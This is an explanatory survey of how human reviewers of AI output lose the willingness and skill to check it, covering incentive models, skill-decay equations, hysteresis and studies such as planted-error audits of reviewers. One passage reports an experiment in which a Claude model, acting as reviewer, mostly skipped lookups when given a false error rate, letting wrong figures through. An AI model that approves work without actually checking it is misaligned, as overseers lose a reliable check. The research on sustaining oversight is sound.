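# How Disengaged Reviewers of AI Lose the Skill to Review: Models of Hysteresis and Recovery

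## Two ways a human check on AI becomes empty

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person examines what an AI system produces or proposes to do, and can correct or stop it. Organisations rely on it for program code, medical images and many other kinds of work, and some laws require it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act does not specify how those people stay competent once the AI does the routine work. A small body of theory examines how reviewers of a reliable AI disengage, how they lose skill through disuse, and whether they regain it when conditions improve.

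Suppose an engineer approves changes that an AI agent writes for her company's software. In the first months she reads every change line by line, because one in ten has a serious fault and she finds most of them. Then the agent improves. After weeks in which careful reading turns up nothing, she begins to skim, approving changes once she has glanced at the summary and checked that the automated tests pass. She could still find a fault if she read carefully. Two years later she has lost that ability, because she has written little code herself and no longer has a feel for where the software tends to break. When, after an outage, her manager asks her to go back to careful reading, she does so in good faith but still misses the faults.

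From the day the reviewer started to skim, her work was nominal oversight, meaning review that formally takes place but would not catch the errors it is meant to catch. At first the cause was incentive, since she could have found the errors but did not think careful checking was worth the effort. Later she lacked the skill to find them even when she tried. The measure of skill here is unaided detection, the share of errors a person finds without the AI or an automated checker.

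Oversight can fail in other ways. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, sufficient understanding of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for oversight by reviewers who cannot in practice judge independently because they lack time, evidence, authority or expertise. A manager can grant time or authority, but willingness and skill are harder to restore because losing one leads to losing the other.

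### One approval record, two explanations

A reviewer who is unwilling to check an AI's work and one who is unable to check it leave the same record, an approved change with no comment. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that build, defend and test software, states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not reviewing. This rule identifies oversight that exists only in name, but it can't show whether the reviewer was unwilling or unable.

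Real records are even harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, over about seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later part. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review at the start of a reviewer's experience to 0.79 at the end. Approvals of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so a general drift towards leniency does not explain the higher approval rate for AI changes.

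Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation because they think a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reason would approve more but inspect just as closely. That inference is weak, since someone who rightly expects fewer faults has less reason to inspect, and better code leaves less to comment on. The study did not measure code quality over time, and all four of the main agents received updates that year. The figures also don't show whether the reviewers could still find faults, and an approval rate in the thirties is far too low to suggest rubber-stamping.

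Conversely, a person who has stopped approving each step may still be watching. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

Finding out whether a reviewer lacks skill or incentive requires planting errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose inserting known errors into an agent's output, and they treat a missed one as direct evidence of degraded judgement. But a capable engineer who wasn't looking could equally miss an error in her ordinary queue. A second test is therefore needed, which gives the same engineer similar faults, no AI, enough time and a strong reason to find them. If she catches 2 of 20 in her normal work but 17 of 20 in the second test, the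 problem is incentive; if she catches only 3 in the second test, it is skill.

The result matters because unwillingness and lost skill need different remedies. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight, which address willingness, and having reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, which addresses skill. A bonus for catching faults will lead an engineer who can no longer recognise them to work long hours and raise false alarms. A refresher course won't help an engineer who already has the skill but is unwilling to use it.

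### How the first cause leads to the second

A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to find, so an hour of careful checking catches fewer, and the reviewer does less of it. Because checking is also how she practices, her skill declines. She then catches a smaller share of the errors the AI still makes, so each hour of checking becomes even less useful.

An example with invented numbers shows how lost skill can keep a reviewer from resuming review. Suppose a careful review takes 40 minutes and the engineer detects 80 percent of faults unaided. When every tenth change has a fault, she finds one for about every 8 hours of reading. When the agent improves to one fault in 200 changes, each find takes about 167 hours, and she stops reviewing. Without practice, her unaided detection rate drops to 40 percent. The company then switches to a cheaper agent with the old error rate of one in ten. Each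 find would now take her nearly 17 hours, twice as long as at the start. If she is willing to spend at most 12 hours per fault, she will not resume checking, so she will not regain the practice.

The reviewer may also become less willing to spend each hour reviewing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a causal theory from practitioners' discussions, proposes that a heavier review load increases the time spent reviewing, which in turn reduces motivation to review. One practitioner called reading 5,000 lines of AI-generated code after the fact "miserable".

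*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, observed that an experienced operator who spends a long time monitoring an automated process may become inexperienced through lack of practice. When this operator takes over in an emergency, the process may swing around its target, whereas a practised operator would bring it smoothly to the new level. Diagnosis also suffers, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only through use and feedback. The first people to monitor automated plants had been manual operators, and Bainbridge warned that the plants relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

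The same paper describes how operators disengage. After a system has worked acceptably for a long time, they no longer monitor it effectively. Making them keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An engineer reviewing an AI's work can likewise record approvals without noticing what they are approving.

Two of Bainbridge's other observations complicate the loop. Even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so poor incentives and rusty skill don't explain every miss. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Some people keep practising for their own reasons, such as status or the confidence of knowing they can take over.

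The evidence that the loop operates in AI review is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Gan and Gan point to colonoscopy, where detection without AI fell after clinics introduced AI assistance, but that observational result cannot by itself distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. The case for lasting loss relies more on models, which use terms from the study of systems with more than one stable state.

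### Two stable states and the line between them

*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes a well-known example from ecology, the shallow lake. Plants on the bed of a clear lake help keep the water clear. As nutrients wash in from the surrounding land, little seems to change until the lake passes a threshold and abruptly turns murky. The plants mostly disappear, and fish then keep the water murky by stirring up sediment and eating the tiny animals that graze on algae. The water clears again only when nutrients fall substantially below their level just before the collapse.

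Scheffer and colleagues give a minimal model of such a system:

dx/dt = a − bx + r · xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here x is the murkiness of the water, a the inflow of nutrients, b the rate at which nutrients leave, and r the strength of recycling within the lake. Recycling switches on around x = h, and the exponent p sets how sharply. Setting b, r and h to 1 and p to 8 keeps the arithmetic easy.

With an inflow of 0.5, the lake can settle at a murkiness of about 0.50 or about 1.45. Both are stable states, meaning that the lake returns to them after a small disturbance. Bistability is having two stable states under the same conditions. The basin boundary between them is at exactly 1, so the lake clears again after a storm that raises its murkiness to 0.95 but moves to the murky state after one that raises it to 1.05.

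If the inflow rises slowly from a level where the water is clear, the lake stays clear until the inflow reaches about 0.66, then turns murky. If the inflow then falls slowly, the lake stays murky until the inflow drops to about 0.39. This gap between the thresholds for collapse and recovery is called hysteresis, and it lets a change persist after its cause has gone. Feedback alone does not guarantee hysteresis. If recycling responds too gently to murkiness, so that the slope of the last term never exceeds b, the lake has one stable state at every inflow and there is no gap.

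A murky lake can be restored by cutting the nutrient inflow below the recovery threshold, or by leaving the inflow alone and moving the lake itself across the basin boundary. Scheffer and colleagues report whole-lake experiments with the second method, in which a temporary, strong reduction in fish brought back permanently clear water, provided that nutrient levels were not too high. For a reviewer, better rewards correspond to the first method and a period of intensive training to the second.

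The lake is a useful illustration, but whether shallow lakes really have two stable states is disputed. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States and found the same pattern that its simulations produced without alternative states. In the 99 lakes with five-year averages, nutrients explained over 80 percent of the variation in chlorophyll, the usual proxy for algae. If longer observation can weaken the evidence for the textbook case of bistability, a model with two stable states of human skill needs evidence beyond its plausibility.

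### What "lasting" can mean

Writers on lost skill often fail to distinguish four claims that have different practical consequences. Suppose the engineer's employer paid her $40 for every fault she caught, stopped, and then started paying it again.

If recovery is merely slow, the $40 is enough. She resumes checking, and practice restores her original skill after perhaps two years. The employer needs to be patient and arrange some cover in the meantime.

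Path dependence means that identical conditions can lead to different long-run outcomes because of different histories. Suppose two engineers use the same agent for the same $40. The one who learned the trade before the agent arrived checks its work carefully, while the one who joined afterwards never starts checking. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove a result of this kind for a mathematical model. When people leave a fixed share of work to the AI, skill settles at a single level. When that share responds to how well the AI performs, two outcomes are possible, and a small difference in starting skill or reliance can determine which one occurs.

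With hysteresis, the engineer stops checking when the payment falls below, say, $20, but starts again only when it rises above $60. Restoring the old $40 would therefore not be enough to get the engineer checking again, though $70 would. The change is strictly irreversible if no available change in conditions, whether in pay, training or time, restores the earlier state. This might happen to a profession once nobody is left who can teach the skill.

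Many authors use "irreversible" more loosely. The UN's climate panel, in a passage quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014), calls a change irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes significantly longer than the disturbance did. By that standard, a skill that fades in three months and returns in two years is irreversibly lost. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) also has "irreversible dependency" in its title, but its equations leave a small capacity for relearning, and it describes recovery from complete dependency as technically possible but extremely slow.

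"Hysteresis" also has a looser sense, from economics. Blanchard and Summers (1986), in *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, asked why unemployment in Western Europe stayed high long after the shocks that had raised it. They used the word to mean that current unemployment depends very strongly on past unemployment. Their preferred explanation was that people with jobs bargain for wages that protect their own positions and ignore people without jobs. In the extreme version, employment drifts without returning to any normal level. Even then, an equal and opposite shock would undo the damage, which is not true of the lake.

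Blanchard and Summers also considered an explanation much closer to the reviewer's case. Unemployed workers lose the chance to maintain their skills, and some become disaffected and stop looking for work. They thought this could explain part of the persistence of unemployment, but doubted that it could explain all of it. They asked why people would accept a permanent loss in response to a temporary downturn. They also stressed that the United States had cut unemployment drastically in 1939 and 1940, after a decade of depression, mostly through higher demand. Employers with a strong enough incentive to hire did so despite any skill the unemployed had lost.

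For human review of AI, the corresponding question is at what point restoring incentives no longer restores the check. The engineer who values a caught fault at 12 hours of her time is a small example. At the old error rate of one in ten, careful reading is worthwhile for her only if she can still catch more than about 56 percent of faults unaided. Below that, her employer must either offer her more than it used to or rebuild her skill first.

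## Why a rational reviewer stops checking an accurate AI

Each time a piece of AI work arrives, the reviewer has to decide whether a careful check is worth the trouble. Suppose the check costs her c, the AI errs with probability e, she finds an existing error with probability s if she looks carefully, and each find is worth b to her. Checking pays when

e · s · b ≥ c

The cost c covers her time, the tedium and the other work she puts off. The error rate e is her estimate, since she rarely knows the true rate. Her skill s is how well she detects errors without help. The reward b includes only what she personally gains, such as a bonus or avoiding a reprimand. The damage a missed error does to her employer counts only as far as she cares about it or has to answer for it.

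The engineer from the earlier example spends 40 minutes on a careful check and values catching a faulty change at 12 hours, or 720 minutes. If one change in ten is faulty and she detects 80 percent of faults, a check is worth an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 720, or about 58 minutes, so she reads carefully. If one in twenty is faulty, a check is worth about 29 minutes, less than the time it takes, so she stops reading carefully.

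Solving the condition for skill gives the effort threshold, the lowest skill at which careful checking still pays:

s* = c / (e · b)

At a fault rate of one in ten, her threshold is 56 percent, as in the earlier example. It rises as faults become rarer, and below one fault in 18 it exceeds 100 percent, so even a perfect reviewer with her costs and rewards would stop checking. The reward needed to keep her checking is b = c / (e · s), so if faults become ten times rarer, each find must be worth ten times as much.

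Stopping is sometimes the right choice. Suppose an escaped fault loses the company 200 hours of work. The reviewer stops checking when faults fall to about one in 14, but the company benefits from her check until they become rarer than about one in 240. Between those two rates, the company wants a check that she has no reason to make, and its oversight is nominal because of incentives. Below one in 240, the check takes more time than it saves even for the company, at least if we ignore the practice it gives her. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similarly benign result for workers who judge the AI's ability correctly. In its model, a better AI leads such workers to spend less effort on each project and complete more projects, and total performance rises.

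### The human–AI contracting paradox

If the company could see the engineer's effort, it could pay her for 40 minutes of careful reading. But a skimmed change looks the same as a carefully read one when both turn out to be correct. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human–AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper, referring to the contract between a firm and the worker who inspects an AI's output. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) explains that because the firm cannot observe effort, it pays for accuracy, so a worker with a nearly perfect AI can submit its output untouched and still collect almost the full reward. The payment needed to prevent this grows in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate.

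An example with invented figures shows how the cost grows. In it, the engineer's time is worth $60 an hour, so a careful check costs her $40, and she cares only about her pay. The company pays her a reward for each change that turns out to be correct and nothing for a faulty one. Checking raises the chance of a correct change by e · s, so the reward must be at least $40 / (e · s) to make checking worthwhile for her. An escaped fault costs the company $12,000. For each change, the totals below add her expected pay to the expected cost of escaped faults.

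| AI error rate | Reward needed per correct change | Total cost with a reviewer who checks | Total cost with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | $730 | $1,200 |
| 7% | $714 | $872 | $840 |
| 0.5% | $10,000 | $10,002 | $60 |

At an error rate of 10 percent, the company pays the reviewer an average of $490 for $40 worth of reading, mostly for changes that were already correct. That is still cheaper than having no reviewer. At 0.5 percent, the company drops her because getting a careful check under this contract would cost more than it saves. If the company could see her effort and pay $40 for each careful check, its total cost would be $52, less than the $60 it loses with the AI alone.

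The figures also show how a firm can come to prefer a worse AI. The company's cheapest option costs $840 with the 7 percent AI but $730 with the 10 percent AI, because the worse AI keeps the reviewer affordable. In this example, the preference disappears once the error rate falls to about 6 percent, when running the AI alone becomes cheaper. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, says a rational firm might choose a less reliable AI, delay adopting advanced AI, or rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures. In an earlier model by Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an employer who wants human effort is more likely to invest less in the AI's reliability.

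According to the same Wharton summary, firms also benefit from an AI with predictable weaknesses. Suppose one change in 200 is faulty, but all the faults fall in a recognisable 5% of changes. One in ten of those changes is then faulty, so the engineer has reason to read them carefully and leave the rest. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to trust the AI as a "third skill", separate from reviewing its output or fixing it.

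Yin and colleagues asked whether a better contract could avoid the paradox. For a risk-neutral worker whose payment rises linearly with accuracy, they prove that the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/e. For any payment that depends only on which finished tasks are correct, including random spot checks and bonuses for reaching a target, they prove a weaker bound, which for the same worker grows with the logarithm of 1/e. If the error rate e falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, 1/e grows a hundredfold and its logarithm only threefold, but both bounds grow without limit as e approaches zero.

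These theorems don't cover a bounty paid only when the reviewer finds a fault. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, the engineer would need $10,000 per find, which she would collect once in 250 reviews, for an expected $40 per check. A bounty is hard to use in practice because the company has to confirm that each reported fault is real, and few people would work through hundreds of unpaid checks for one large prize.

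Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying workers a bonus for each one they correct, which makes the bonuses smaller and more frequent. The incentive then depends on how often the firm plants errors, so it remains however accurate the AI becomes. But their model assumes that a worker at full effort catches every error. A reviewer whose skill has faded catches fewer planted errors too, so s falls and the bonus needed rises again.

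### Doing the work, checking it or approving it blind

Many workers can also ignore the AI and do the task themselves. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this wider choice for a single task. The worker chooses d, the probability of delegating the task to the AI, and v, the effort she puts into verifying the result. If she detects an error, she redoes the task by hand. More effort detects more errors, with diminishing returns, and a worker with higher "verification reliability" detects more for the same effort. After adding up the value of success, the loss from failure and the costs of doing, checking and redoing the work, her utility has the form

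U = g + d · f(v)

Here g is what she would get without AI, and f(v) is the extra she gets from delegating with verification effort v.

The abrupt switches come from the way d enters this formula. The worker first finds the effort v that maximizes f. If that maximum is even slightly positive, each additional bit of delegation helps her, so she delegates everything, and if it is slightly negative, she delegates nothing. Depending on her abilities, she ends up with manual work, verified delegation or blind delegation, and a tiny difference in ability can move her from manual work to either form of delegation.

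Huang and colleagues' illustrative parameter values show the size of the jump. A worker succeeds 75 percent of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time. If the task takes her 1 unit of effort by hand and success is worth 14 more to her than failure, the jump comes at a verification reliability of about 0.35. Just below that level, she does everything herself. Just above it, she delegates everything, verifies at about three quarters of maximum effort and catches about 35 percent of the AI's errors. Becoming a slightly better checker therefore lowers her success rate from 75 to 74 percent, which she accepts because delegating saves her effort.

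The damage is greater for a worker who can barely verify the AI's work. When the effort of doing the task by hand rises from just under 1.4 units to just over, she switches from manual work to delegating to the AI without checking, and her success rate falls from 75 to 65 percent. She weighs only her own loss from a failure, which is smaller than her employer's, and she has no bias or false belief about the AI.

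In the model, the change between verified and blind delegation is less abrupt. A worker who has already delegated starts to verify when the first bit of effort is worthwhile. This is the same effort condition as before, except that the burden of redoing the work is subtracted from the reward. Under the model's standard assumptions, her effort then rises gradually from zero as her ability increases. The sharp jumps therefore occur in the decision to delegate, and someone whose job is only to review would slip gradually into blind approval.

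Huang and colleagues show that even the sharp jumps soften if delegation becomes more costly the more a worker delegates, in an extension where some workers delegate only part of the work. In another extension, workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much over a wider range of abilities.

They used the records of one clinician reading chest X-rays to show how real data could supply the model's parameters. Over 38 cases, the clinician matched the expert diagnosis 44.7 percent of the time when working alone and 39.5 percent with the AI, which scored 36.8 percent by itself. Using the AI cut the time per case by about a third. These results are consistent with someone accepting less accuracy to save time, but one clinician and 38 cases are too few to test the theory.

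### Attention in smaller amounts

So far the reviewer has had only two options, to do a full careful check or to skip it. Rational inattention, an approach from economics, instead treats attention as a limited resource that people use in whatever amount seems worthwhile. The engineer can spend 2, 12 or 40 minutes on a change. Boyacı and colleagues, whom Qi and Wang cite, take a similar approach. They model a decision maker with limited cognitive capacity and find that machine advice can raise overall accuracy while changing the kinds of error people make and how much mental effort they use.

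Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple model of checking time as a continuous choice. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes a reviewer κ minutes on average, and the chance of still having missed it shrinks exponentially as she keeps looking. Repairing a found error costs R minutes, and an escaped one costs C minutes later. The best checking time is

V = κ · ln(e / e₀), where e₀ = κ / (C − R)

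and zero whenever the AI's error rate e is below e₀.

In Lijo's example, it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with one the reviewer misses, which puts the cut-off e₀ at about 0.85 percent. The best checking time is about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10 percent, less than one minute at 1 percent, and zero below 0.85 percent. For error rates from the cut-off to well above it, the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85 percent, because the reviewer uses each improvement in the AI to save time. That share falls only when the AI's error rate drops below the cut-off and she has stopped checking.

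Effort reaches zero in this model because even the first minute of checking has a limited return. If one draft in 200 has an error, that minute saves an average of about 0.6 minutes of later trouble, so the engineer does better not to start. If a brief glance were enough to reveal the worst errors, she would always glance. That may be why she still skims the summary after she has stopped reading the code. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), the worker's best effort is likewise zero above a certain level of AI proficiency.

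Lijo's worker counts all the time later lost to an escaped error, even when somebody else loses it. An employee who counts only a tenth of that time, 60 minutes instead of 600, has a cut-off error rate of 10 percent, so she would stop checking an AI that made an error in one draft out of eleven.

### Evidence that effort falls as AI improves

The best-known test with people, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, predates today's AI agents. In it, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications for a post that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. The others received recommendations from an algorithm and knew whether it was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent, or always. The recruiters practised on 12 applications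 with feedback, then judged 32 without it. They earned about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 85 percent algorithm followed its advice more often, spent less time on each application, and clicked on fewer details than those with the 75 percent algorithm. They also did significantly worse on a score that combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence.

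The accuracy finding is fragile. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the results as 74.4 percent correct decisions with the better algorithm and 75.4 percent with the worse one, practically a tie. He also points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentages. They described the better algorithm as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as having performed "well" and made "some". Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the time and effort results, which are the ones that bear on the effort condition.

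In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the 75 percent algorithm spent more time and clicked more than any other group, including the one with no AI. This doesn't fit his model, in which people work hardest when an AI provides no information, so the group with no AI should have put in the most effort. A mediocre AI may give people recommendations to argue with, an effect the effort condition leaves out.

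Later work with people also supports the link between AI quality and effort. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found in an online fact-checking experiment that participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Lijo also cites a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of checking an AI against what was at stake.

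Lijo's own experiment followed the effort condition much more literally, but its reviewer was an AI. The reviewer, a Claude Sonnet model, received short briefs drafted by another AI, each with nine financial figures. It could look up the figures one at a time in company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average whenever more than 4.5 percent of drafts had an error.

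When the instructions gave a true error rate of 2 percent, three in four reviews involved no lookups. At 5 percent, just over half of the reviews covered every figure, and from 10 percent upwards all of them did. Overall, 96 percent of the 120 reviews involved either no lookups or all nine. This contradicts Lijo's model, which predicts gradual checking. Skipping every lookup was also not quite the best policy, even at 2 percent, because a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors and would have saved slightly more time than it took.

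Lijo then told the reviewer that the error rate was 3 percent when it was really 30. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the true rate. It corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so wrong figures went out only because it hadn't looked up those lines.

This experiment shows that a false belief about the error rate can be enough to make a check ineffective, even when the reviewer can still find the errors. It is not direct evidence about people. Lijo tested one model and wrote the costs into its instructions, so the model only had to do the arithmetic.

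### Bias and fatigue instead of calculation

Many psychologists would say that calculation has little to do with why people stop checking. The studies of automation bias that Qi and Wang review find that people accept automated advice too readily, and in one study wrong AI output led radiologists to make wrong diagnoses in cases they would otherwise have got right. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching for rare events applies however much a person wants to catch them.

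Dell'Acqua's experiment gives some evidence that fatigue is not the whole explanation. He assigned the algorithms at random and gave every recruiter the same number of applications, so tiredness alone would not explain why those with the better algorithm spent less time. Recruiters in all groups worked faster in the second half of the task, but their accuracy hardly changed. But the task took about an hour, and months of reviewing nearly perfect work could have a different effect.

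People also sometimes trust AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues found that their fact-checkers gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Yet the same people worked less when the AI was confident. A single bias in favour of machines would not produce both results. They fit better with people roughly weighing effort against benefit while holding some mistaken beliefs. The effort condition can roughly describe what reviewers do even if they never calculate it.

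The reason a reviewer stopped checking matters more once conditions change. If she correctly weighs the effort of checking against its benefit, she resumes as soon as the reward or the error rate is high enough, provided that she still has the skill. Her effort doesn't depend directly on how much she checked before, so any lasting change in it has to come through her skill.

Mistaken beliefs make a reviewer's effort depend on past conditions as well as current ones. Suppose the company switches to the cheaper agent from the earlier example, while the engineer still believes that only one change in 200 is faulty. With her old skill, checking would be worth the effort again, but she doesn't know it. Because she only skims, she finds few of the faults that would correct her belief. Qi and Wang cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether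 it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little. The engineer could keep skimming, even with her skill intact and her old pay restored, until an outage or a published error rate changed her mind.

Fatigue works on a shorter cycle, making each further check in a shift harder until the engineer rests. By itself, it would make checking worse every afternoon and better the next morning, with no lasting collapse. But an exhausted engineer who skims loses as much practice as one who has calculated that careful reading isn't worth the effort. A larger bonus might bring the second engineer back to careful reading at once, while the exhausted one needs shorter shifts.

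## How the ability to find errors fades without practice

How much an engineer who skims loses depends on how fast unpractised skill fades, and on whether the reviewing she still does counts as practice. Most models of the process use some version of one equation:

ds/dt = r(1 − p)(M − s) − k · p · s

Here s is the reviewer's ability to detect errors unaided, M is the highest level she can reach, and p is her delegation, the share of the work she leaves to the AI without doing or checking it. The learning rate r sets how fast practice closes the gap between s and M, and the decay rate k sets how fast she loses skill she does not use. A beginner therefore gains more from practice than an expert does and loses less from disuse.

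Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, uses the equation in this form. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, give learning and forgetting the same speed, so an analyst who uses AI half the time ends up with half of her potential skill. With separate speeds and fixed delegation, skill settles at

s = M · r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + k · p]

In the earlier example, where one change in ten was faulty, the engineer needed to detect at least 56 percent of faults for careful checking to be worthwhile. If she can detect at most 80 percent even with full practice, and she learns as fast as she forgets, she has to do or check 70 percent of the work herself to stay at 56 percent. If she learns nine times as fast as she forgets, 21 percent of the work is enough. The ratio of the two speeds therefore matters a lot in practice, but Krakauer notes that no study has yet measured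 the quantities in his model together.

### A decay curve with numbers

When the engineer delegates everything, only the forgetting term remains, and her skill halves at regular intervals. Krakauer estimates a half-life of about 48 days for cognitive skills and 106 days for physical ones. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) also gives a half-life of weeks to months for cognitive skills, but in its model skill falls towards a floor that can be above zero. The table shows the engineer's skill falling from 80 percent with a 48-day half-life, once with no floor and once with an invented floor of 30 percent.

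| Days without practice | Unaided detection, decay to zero | Unaided detection, decay to a floor of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 25 | 56% | 65% |
| 48 | 40% | 55% |
| 96 | 20% | 43% |
| 365 | under 1% | 30% |

Without a floor, her ability to find errors drops below the 56 percent threshold after about 25 days. With the 30 percent floor, this takes about 45 days. With a 60 percent floor, it would never drop below the threshold, and checking would become worthwhile again once the error rate and reward returned to their old levels. The height of the floor can therefore determine whether disuse lastingly reduces her willingness to check.

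The "under 1 percent" figure is hard to believe for an engineer with years of experience, and the half-life behind it comes from indirect evidence. Krakauer fitted the half-life to a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 data points from 53 studies of skill after a period without use. Skill loss was close to zero immediately after training and about 1.4 standard deviations after a year. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after a year performs worse than about 92 percent of people do immediately after training.

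That is a large loss, but standard deviations do not show how much skill is left, so we can't tell from the trend whether skill decays to zero or levels off above it. Gan and Gan also cite a 2020 review of safety-critical professions, which found that how well people retain a skill depends on their initial training, later practice and the complexity of the task. A veteran reviewer's skill could decay much more slowly than average.

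### What the variants imply for recovery

In the standard equation, the further skill has fallen, the faster it recovers with practice. Suppose the engineer returns to full practice after the year in the table and relearns as fast as she forgot. Her skill gets back to 56 percent in about 83 days if it had no floor, and in about 51 days with the 30 percent floor. Until then, checking is not worthwhile for her, so someone else has to keep her practising.

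*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members copy successful peers and whose skills grow and erode at separate speeds. The speed of erosion has no effect on when a population that relies on AI returns to unaided work, because anyone who gives up AI after long use starts with almost no skill, however quickly it eroded, and must regain enough before being tempted back to AI. In Lambiotte's example, the population starts to return once AI-assisted work is worth less than about 32 percent of an expert's unaided work. Doubling the speed of relearning raises that figure to 49 percent.

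Recovery is harder in the model by Huang and Vishnoi, who multiply both the learning and the forgetting term by s(1 − s), with the ceiling set at 1. A person then needs some skill to gain more, and someone with none never improves. Similarly, an engineer who cannot recognise a fault learns little from reading code that contains one. Suppose two people practise full time, one starting at 10 percent of full skill and the other at 1 percent. The weaker one takes 16 percent longer to reach half of full skill under the standard equation, and 81 percent longer under Huang and Vishnoi's.

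The same multiplier slows forgetting at low skill. Under full delegation in their model, skill takes about nine times as long to fall from 10 percent to 1 percent as from 50 to 10, so people are slow to reach the levels from which recovery is hardest. Huang and Vishnoi describe the multiplier as a mathematical choice, not an empirical claim about learning. Measuring where skill settles would not test the multiplier, because both equations give the same final level for any fixed amount of delegation. Researchers would have to follow people as they recover from very low skill to find out which equation is more accurate.

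*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models skill loss as dependent on how far a worker is behind the AI. The workers furthest behind lose skill fastest when the firm leaves the task to the AI, and regain it fastest when the firm involves them again. The model assumes that workers at or above the AI's level keep their skill without practice. That assumption suits a paper about workers whom the AI outperforms, but it would fit poorly for an expert reviewer who has stopped reading the AI's output.

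Two other changes make full recovery less certain. In Krakauer's model, the ceiling M depends on how much of the tool's working a user can reconstruct, so practice with an opaque AI cannot bring a former expert back to the old level. Gan and Gan add a delay before training takes effect. If training takes four periods to work and a tenth of the skill is lost in each, an organisation must start with about 37 percent more skill than it needs to avoid falling short before the new training helps.

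### Evidence that people lose skills they once had

Some of the best evidence of loss comes from research outside generative AI. Gan and Gan summarise a simulator study by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Cognitive skills also decayed faster in the 1998 meta-analysis, and finding a fault in code is much closer to the cognitive side of flying. Krakauer also cites a three-year study of drivers' satellite navigation in which spatial memory declined in proportion to use. The heavier users had not started with a poorer sense of direction, so it is less likely that poor navigators simply chose to use the device more.

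Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They needed to do those tasks, so weak motivation is unlikely to explain the lapse.

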